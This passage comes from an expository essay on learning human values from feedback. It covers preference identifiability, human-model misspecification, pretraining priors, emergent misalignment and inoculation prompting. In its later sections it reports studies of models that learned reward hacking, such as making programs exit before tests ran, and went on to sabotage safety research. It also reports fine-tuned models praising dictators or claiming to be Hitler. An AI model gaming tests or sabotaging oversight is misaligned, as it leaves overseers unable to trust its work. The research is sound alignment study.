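The demonstrators in these tests were computer programs designed around how the robot would interpret them. Real people may not know how the robot will interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair of strategies depends on both players being able to agree on a code in advance, and that a person can't be programmed to follow one. But they predict that experienced users will start to teach, whether or not the designers expected it. A learner that assumes its users are only doing the task, not teaching, may then misinterpret the most helpful ones.

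### Whether alignment needs language

People can also just tell a system what they want. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustly aligning an AI system's values with ours. The argument has three steps:

1. Aligning an AI system is a *principal–agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
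2. Such problems come from a lack of shared information and not from conflicting values as such.
3. Language is uniquely good at conveying information, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

LaCroix adds that behaviour is too ambiguous to replace language, and that asking someone what they want is much faster than watching them until it becomes clear.

The second step relies on an economic result that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants. But a contract works only if someone can enforce it. A system might have perfect information about what we want and still pursue something else, and if we couldn't stop it, sharing more information wouldn't help. LaCroix's own definition of the alignment problem fits this case better than the second step does, because it lists a misaligned objective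 and unequal information as separate possible causes.

The third step shows that language is useful, but not that it is necessary. In principle, enough simple signals together can also be very specific. Ten error-free labels on well-chosen pairs could identify one goal out of 1,024, and twenty could identify one out of about a million. Each label settles one feature of the goal, so labels can be combined too.

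Language has a clearer advantage when the learner isn't considering the right goal at all. If its list of possible goals leaves out short code, no number of labels will add it, but the sentence "keep it short" could add it at once. Labels usually depend on language anyway, since annotators need instructions to know what they are choosing between. This supports LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment, more than it supports the claim that alignment is impossible without language.

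Language needs a convention too. "Write good code" is as ambiguous as a click if the speaker and the assistant disagree about what good code is. Asking may not settle the matter. In Weaver's example, Mr. Y asks whether Mr. X understands him, and Mr. X may say yes without having understood.

LaCroix doubts that language models have the linguistic ability that alignment requires, arguing that they learn the form of language without its meaning, and thinks the success of RLHF has little bearing on alignment in general. But LaCroix also allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems. A receiver in a signalling game needs only a functional grasp. If an assistant reliably responds to the request "handle empty files" by writing code that handles them, the request has worked, whether or not the assistant understands it in some further sense. Current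 models can follow long written specifications in this way, so they seem to meet at least this version of LaCroix's condition. A model could meet it and still act against what the speaker wanted, which is why LaCroix calls language necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

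## The view that behaviour reveals no values without assumptions about the person

An annotator who wants code that works but misses its faults may choose the tidy program every time, and so may one who wants code that looks good and judges its looks well. A learner that sees only their choices can't tell which kind of annotator made them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a perfect record of what someone would do in every possible situation fits any goal, unless we assume something about how people turn goals into actions.

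This claim is much stronger than the claim that a person's reward remains ambiguous even under a correct model of them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under such a model, noisily rational behaviour determines the reward for each action up to potential shaping. Without assumptions about the person, even watching them in more environments would not determine their goal.

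### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes everything that comes between wanting something and doing it, such as beliefs, attention, habits and mistakes. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

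The learner is given the policy π and must infer the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every reward function, some planner produces π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

Here are six explanations of an annotator who always chooses the tidy program:

| What the annotator wants | How they choose |
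|---|---|
| Good-looking code | Judge looks well and pick the program they like more |
| Working code | Assume that tidy programs work |
| Ugly code | Judge looks well and pick the program they like less |
| Nothing | Click on the tidy program out of habit |
| To click on the tidy program | Do what they want |
| Not to click on the tidy program | Do the opposite of what they want |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the explanations by habit, by wanting to click and by wanting not to click *degenerate* pairs, and anyone can construct such pairs for any behaviour π. In the habit pair, the planner always outputs π and every reward is zero. In the wanting-to-click pair, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. In the wanting-not-to-click pair, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward,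 and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

The same reversal works for any pair of planner p and reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and acts against that wish with equal skill. The annotator who wants good-looking code and the one who wants ugly code are an example.

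If we run the tidy program on an empty file and the annotator sees it fail, they may switch to the ugly one. They may have wanted working code all along, or they may want good-looking code and have given in to social pressure when someone pointed out a fault. To prefer the first explanation, we have to assume that people choose better when they know more, which is reasonable but not something we learned from the clicks.

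A learner that only had to copy the annotator would not need to choose between the six explanations, since it would pick the tidy program under any of them. The choice matters when a system is supposed to do better than the person. Paul Christiano argues in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015) that inferring someone's goals is hard even in the "easy" case of unlimited data and computing power, because the learner is looking for a better policy than the one it observes.

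Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how much a system could lose by acting on the wrong goal. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. They apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose an assistant can write working code or good-looking code, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. The largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always writes working code could lose all of that, while one that chooses by tossing a coin could lose 1 on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. These are worst cases, and their likelihood depends on how plausible each goal is, which the behaviour doesn't show.

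### Why simplicity may not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A learner might try to reject strange pairs in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that outputs a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any program that outputs a matching pair can be made to output the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no program for a matching pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The habit pair's program needs the 1,000,000 bits for the policy and perhaps 100 more to set every reward to zero and make the planner ignore the reward function. It is therefore within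 200 bits of the shortest possible program for a matching pair, however complicated the person is.

This does not show that the true pair is more complex. It would be the simplest pair if the shortest way to produce someone's behaviour were to write down what they want and how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, arguing that it has to contain a great deal of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour, despite a long search.

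The argument from detail is weak, because behaviour is also complicated and might already contain all that detail. The disagreement between cultures is better evidence. If two observers can know everything a person does and still disagree about which of that person's actions are mistakes, choosing a pair seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the true pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would need only two extra minus signs. A strict preference for shorter programs might favour the true pair by a few bits, but this margin depends on the programming language. The reversed pair could be shorter in a language where "take the lowest" is a basic instruction and "take the highest" is not.

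The argument depends on the choice of language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair, making that pair the simplest, but they would need to know the pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner or reverse a reward function. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They also show that the habit pair remains simple if the measure of complexity includes running time.

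### The assumptions people already share

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. Their result doesn't rule out learning values from feedback, but a learner needs some of these assumptions to do it.

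A modest assumption about a person can rule out many interpretations of their behaviour. If people usually choose what they want over what they don't, the annotator doesn't want ugly code. If they also act in ways they believe will serve their goals, each goal we infer can help us find others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, whose flu shot lets an observer infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The same reasoning extends to events nobody has seen her face, such as unprecedented catastrophes. But these inferences could be wrong if she got the shot only because her employer required it.

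Stronger assumptions let a learner infer more but are more likely to be false. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning a task. If we assume only that the person's average losses from bad choices eventually vanish, their behaviour reveals their preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If we assume they are noisily rational, we can limit the error in the inferred rewards. The paper notes, however, that perfect noisy rationality would require people to estimate the value of every action exactly.

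Other researchers assume a particular kind of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from their actions. The method assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the rationality parameter β vary with the context, so that labels count for less where bias is likely. This could help a reward model avoid learning a preference for tidy but broken programs if the developer already regards those labels as biased. The method assumes that a true reward function underlies the labels.

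Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models the person's bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a situation where a rational person moves away from a hole whatever their goal, while an optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward. The learner can infer from this where the larger reward is, but only if it knows that the person is optimistic.

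### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

A developer who doesn't know which biases people have might try to learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that expects only random errors can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. A learner that had seen the student underestimate other tasks could infer that the student wanted to finish earlier.

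Their learner first used a demonstrator's behaviour in tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. It then kept this planner fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's behaviour in new tasks. This requires the demonstrator to plan the same way in every task. A second version, which had no tasks with known rewards, started with a planner trained to be optimal, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

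Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system could collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards the learner had inferred:

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
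| Assumed an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The learner that did not start from an optimal planner illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When the demonstrator was optimal, this learner correctly predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour, but it had not separated the two correctly.

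Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner with an exact planner achieved 98% of the maximum reward, while one that learned its planner from known rewards achieved 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the planners available in 2019. But when the demonstrator was noisily rational, the exact planner's score fell to 9%, while the learned planner scored 91%.

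Applying this method to annotators would require tasks where the goal is known. A developer could pay people to identify working programs and check their answers with tests. That would measure how often they miss faults only if they are trying to find them, and some may be trying to finish quickly instead. Their errors would also have to be similar on the tasks the developer cares about, but someone who misses faults in short programs may make different mistakes when judging medical advice.

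### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that, under certain conditions, they usually do.

Hong and colleagues proved that when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and still lead the learner to a very wrong reward function. They did this by constructing a worst case, a person who deviates from the model only at the precise actions in the learner's data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

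Their positive result assumes that as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla. The technical name for the full condition is *strong log-concavity*. When it holds for both the real person and the model,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

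The error in the model is the *KL divergence* between the real and predicted choices, which is zero when their probabilities match. The constant c measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

In their simulations, demonstrators were short-sighted, misunderstood their environment or were still learning the task. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the human model more like the players, the learner's estimate of the goal improved steadily. But the learner had to find only one number,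 the position of the landing pad, and the experimenters had told the players to land there, so they already knew that the crashes were mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that the squared difference between two reward functions can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the difference large but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Reversing the signs of tiny rewards makes the difference small but turns the best behaviour into the worst. They instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

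By this measure, every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is vulnerable to small errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, annotators choose a program 50.25% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is lower by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in the human model could therefore reverse the inferred preference. An almost even split may mean that annotators hardly care which program is better, but in Xing's model of attention it can also come from a large difference that they rarely notice.

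They also prove that a learner can go badly wrong if its assumption about how much a person discounts later rewards is off by any amount, however small. The delivery robot from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.9, the person's discount is really 0.89, and the learner considers a version of the reward function shaped by giving the park a potential of −1,000:

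| Discount | Reward function | Value of park route | Value of road route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Original | 9 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | Shaped | 9 | 6.5 |
| 0.89 | Original | 8.9 | 6.45 |
| 0.89 | Shaped | −1.1 | 6.45 |

At a discount of 0.9 the two functions are interchangeable, so a learner that sees the person go through the park could infer either. At the person's real discount, the shaped function makes the road the better route. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions affect the environment.

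In the example, a small error becomes a large one only if the potential is enormous. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid the problem by considering a narrower range of reward functions, but the true one would have to be among them. Hong and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real settings. Both papers show that small errors can be disastrous, but not how often they are. Hong and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that common biases do little harm in simple tasks with few possible goals.

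Some errors in the human model are harmless. Skalse and Abate note that if a person is noisily rational and the learner's only error is the value of β, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. This result doesn't cover annotators whose attention varies from one pair to the next.

Larger errors can reverse the conclusion. A robot may be wrong about which options a person had, as in the earlier example of the unknown shortcut. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) point out in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that, in the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available choice for their worst and infers the opposite of what they want.

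### What could support a human model

A good fit to the data is weak evidence that a model of human behaviour is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be described as noisily rational under some reward function. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will therefore always find a reward function that fits, even if the person is nothing like the model.

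Predicting what people do in new situations is a harder test, but it has limits too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that the agent acts on a model of the world. Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that even accurate predictions wouldn't be enough.

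Experiments that change one influence at a time can reveal more about the planner. A developer could vary how much time annotators have, whether they see the program run, or what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that such beliefs change people's preferences. If annotators choose the tidy program 90% of the time after a glance but 20% of the time after watching it fail, anyone can tell that their choices depend heavily on seeing the fault, without having to decide what the annotators want.

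Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice calling Bob's bet in poker. She may want his money and believe that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two goals are opposites. If we could see that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would need to know which part of her thinking represents her chance of winning, and for a human brain that would require a theory of what its activity means.

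Each of these sources supports a conclusion about goals only with a further assumption. With paid tasks, we assume that people want what we pay them for, and when we ask them directly, we assume that they know what they want and say so. These assumptions are like Dretske's channel conditions, because feedback can inform a learner about the goal only while the assumptions hold.

Whether such assumptions have to be normative depends partly on what a goal is. If the brain stores goals separately from the processes that pursue them, a claim about someone's goals is a factual claim that neuroscience might eventually test. But there may be no such separation. A programmer might say, after seeing a list of rare bugs, that reliability matters most, then a week later go back to choosing code that is pleasant to read. One observer might treat the considered judgement as the goal and the later choices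 as lapses. Another might think the list caused a brief worry and the everyday choices show what the programmer really cares about. The observers could agree on every fact about the programmer's behaviour and still disagree about whether an assistant should follow the judgement or the everyday choices.

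## The view that a learner with enough prior knowledge needs little feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't learn from watching them. A language model may get many of these from human writing. Before developers collect any feedback, they train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage known as *pretraining*. In that text, people explain what they want, complain about what they got and argue about who made a mistake. If a pretrained model already represents most of the goals people have, feedback only has to pick out the intended goal rather than describe it.

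### A short answer to a long question

A "yes" may carry only 1 bit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a key that unlocks the question's content.

On 1 June 1944, for example, the BBC broadcast a line from a poem by Verlaine about the sobbing of violins. Only listeners who knew the code could recognize it as a "yes" to the question of whether the D-Day invasion was imminent.

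A preference label can work in the same way, although the encyclopedia doesn't discuss labels. A learner that knows nothing about programming finds out only which of two strings of characters someone clicked on. A learner that has processed thousands of code reviews may detect that one program handles empty files and the other has better comments. It can then take the click to show whether this person cares more about reliability or readability. The label supplies at most 1 bit in both cases, but prior knowledge lets the second learner apply it to programs nobody has labelled.

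### One goal out of a thousand

Suppose a pretrained model has narrowed down what a person might want to 1,000 equally likely goals, and can predict which of two answers would better serve each goal. Identifying the person's goal takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or just under 10, so ten error-free labels on well-chosen pairs are enough.

If the annotator is right 90% of the time, each label supplies at most 0.53 bits of information, so the learner needs at least 19 labels. A simple method is to divide up the goals with ten yes-or-no questions, collect five independent labels for each question, and take the majority answer. These 50 labels identify the right goal about 92% of the time.

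A Bayesian learner uses labels more efficiently. It starts with a *prior*, which gives each goal a probability. After each label, it multiplies every goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have given the label, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the learner also knows from pretraining which goals are common, it needs even less feedback. Suppose ten of the goals share 90% of the prior probability and the other 990 share the rest. The learner's uncertainty is then about 4.5 bits, and the minimum average number of labels falls from 19 to nine.

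Marklund and colleagues concluded that a safe objective would need an impractical number of bits. That conclusion may be weaker for a learner with enough prior knowledge, because their limit applies to the information the designer's message adds, and pretraining could supply much of the rest.

The prior knowledge that reduces the need for feedback puts people with unusual goals at a disadvantage. Each of the 990 rare goals starts out about 890 times less likely than each common one. A label that separates two goals changes their odds by a factor of nine, so a rare goal overtakes a common one only when at least four more labels favor it than favor the common one.

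### Training examples as evidence of character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, apply a similar idea to the character of an AI assistant. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting what someone will write next requires some model of that person. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. They predict that training on a particular response to a request will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

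For example, they advise against training an assistant to say that it doesn't know its confidential instructions, and would rather train it to say that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the instructions secret, but the false one is evidence that the assistant is willing to lie.

Their account would explain *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports such behavior in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that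 the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the request might matter. Suppose a model starts out 99% confident that the assistant is helpful and 1% confident that it is malicious. A helpful assistant writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and two raise it to 96%. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant might supply it 90% of the time, in which case the example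 doesn't change the odds. Training a neural network isn't literally Bayesian updating, so this is only an analogy.

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data aren't harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes didn't have this effect.

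Human votes on one subject can also affect how a model behaves on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a website where users vote on answers, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, so the votes were related to something broader than chemistry. But the upvoted answers caused some too, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, which can overwrite a model's earlier safety training.

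### The same response to a different request

If a training example is evidence about character, changing the request should change what a model learns from the same response. Tan and colleagues tested this with *inoculation prompting*. During training, they added an instruction to produce the behaviour they didn't want the model to learn. They then tested the model without the instruction.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculating instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Similarly, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. An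 instruction that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, didn't help.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge directly. They trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". An instruction that relied on this association then worked as an inoculation, although the same instruction hadn't worked before the model learned the association.

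A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the request also affects what models learn from rewards. Their models practised on coding tasks with flawed tests and learned *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task measures success to get a high reward. Jose and Stastny report in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that these models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

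Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as making a program exit before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. But when they told the models in the prompt that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Training rewarded the same cheating with either prompt, so the difference came from what the prompt implied about cheating. The effect may not hold for all models, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the ones they tested.

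### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation may hide an unwanted lesson instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for a class. A GPT-4.1 model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class.

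In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on harmless personal facts that happened to match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the same unusual formatting as the training data. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this. But giving the models that instruction after training brought the claim back almost every time, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often did too.

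Other researchers have found similar leaks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that, after inoculation with an invented word, prompts negating the instruction often still triggered the unwanted behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour produce internal states similar to the inoculation prompt's.

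A learner that worked out what each instruction implied about the assistant's character should respond differently to an instruction and its opposite. These results look more like a learner generalizing by resemblance. Its prior knowledge still determines what it treats as similar, but its idea of similarity may not match ours.

### How prior knowledge can select the wrong goal

Emergent misalignment is evidence that models can learn a lot from a little data, but also that they can learn something their developers didn't intend. The developers wanted to change how a model wrote code, and the model's prior associations caused its character to change too. The same could happen with ordinary feedback. Suppose annotators for a customer service assistant choose short replies because customers are busy. If short replies in the pretraining text often come from irritated staff, the assistant may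 learn to be rude as well as brief. When a learner draws a conclusion like this from only a few labels, there are few others that could correct it.

Different data can also lead to different kinds of misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed widely in which behaviours had increased. A developer who checks only the overall rate could therefore miss what the model learned from the data.

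Changing the prior on purpose is difficult. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, defended this opinion in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In a separate test, documents that linked hacking with particular ethical views did lead to models with those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

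### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model can represent a goal without pursuing it. It may be able to describe exactly what an annotator wants and still write something else, much as the German high command learned from its intelligence service what the Verlaine broadcast meant but failed to alert the army corps in Normandy. A model that has learned to imitate many characters can imitate cruel ones as well as kind ones.

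Marks and colleagues think that feedback can shape which character a model presents, but they are unsure how fully that character explains the model's behaviour. On one view they discuss, the model is like a simulator with no aims of its own, so a well-meaning assistant character is enough. On another, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the assistant only when this serves them. If so, feedback could select a good character without changing those goals.

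Developers could partly separate what a model knows about a person's values from what it pursues by testing each. In the coding example, they could ask the model to predict which programs a person will choose, then see which kind it writes for that person. If it predicts that the person will choose reliable code but writes code that merely looks tidy, more labels about the person's preferences probably won't help. Good results on both tests would be encouraging, but the model might still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

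### Rewards that contain no information

Sometimes a model improves during training even though the feedback gives it no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found this when training models to solve mathematics problems. These experiments don't involve human feedback, because the rewards in such training normally come from a program that checks the final answer. Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the test they used.

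| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answers | 27.1 |
| Certain incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

If we treat the coin toss as a scrambled signal, the correct rewards added only 7.7 points. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from the bad rewards or got worse.

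Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to *clipping*, a part of the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probability of an output. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change. If a word's probability is already 90%, it can't rise by 20% because it would exceed 100%, so the limit only restricts how far it can fall. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included writing solutions in the style of computer code, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Before training, answers in this style were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers.

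This change of style can't fully explain the gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, using code for every answer would have raised overall accuracy only from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of that gain.

Memorized answers may account for some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test on newly generated calculations, which the model can't have seen in pretraining. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones made performance collapse.

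Memorization may not fully explain the gains from random rewards either. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some researchers have found such gains in models outside the Qwen family and consider the effect of clipping too small to explain them. They attribute the gains to how strong the model was before training. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

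The starting scores may also make the gains look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. That is higher than the 70.8% Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. The model also tended to repeat itself at the end of its answers, so some of its early failures may have had little to do with mathematics.

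### Selecting a goal or releasing a habit

These experiments make it unclear why training on a small amount of human feedback succeeds. The model may have learned what people want from a few labels, or training may have brought out a habit it already had, which almost any labels would have brought out.

Developers can reverse or randomize the labels to test whether feedback selects a goal or brings out a habit the model already has. If it selects a goal, reversed labels should select a different one and random labels should select no particular goal. If it brings out a habit, the model should improve in about the same way with any labels. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math behaved as though training had mostly brought out a habit, but on fresh calculations it needed correct rewards to improve. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using bad rewards as a routine control and testing several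 families of models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model could already reach from its starting point, since these rewards contain no information about correctness. A developer could subtract the improvement with random rewards from the improvement with real labels to estimate how much the labels contributed.

What fine-tuning releases is harder to determine. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) distinguishes *erosion*, in which a model drifts back to how it behaved before safety training, from *amplification*, in which training strengthens a particular pattern inside it. Both can produce the same outward behavior. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions and found that their scores on the same questions correlated only modestly, at about 0.3. This is evidence against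 simple erosion, since a model that had merely returned to its earlier state should have similar scores.

Nadaf's experiments support amplification. Nadaf had a model process the same text after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. Blocking this pattern while training the model on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and blocking a random pattern made no difference. When Nadaf added the pattern to a model without this training, the model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so the pattern existed before the fine-tuning. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model. In that model, insecure code caused no more misalignment than the same code with an educational purpose, which doesn't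 fit the idea that models respond to the intention behind the data.

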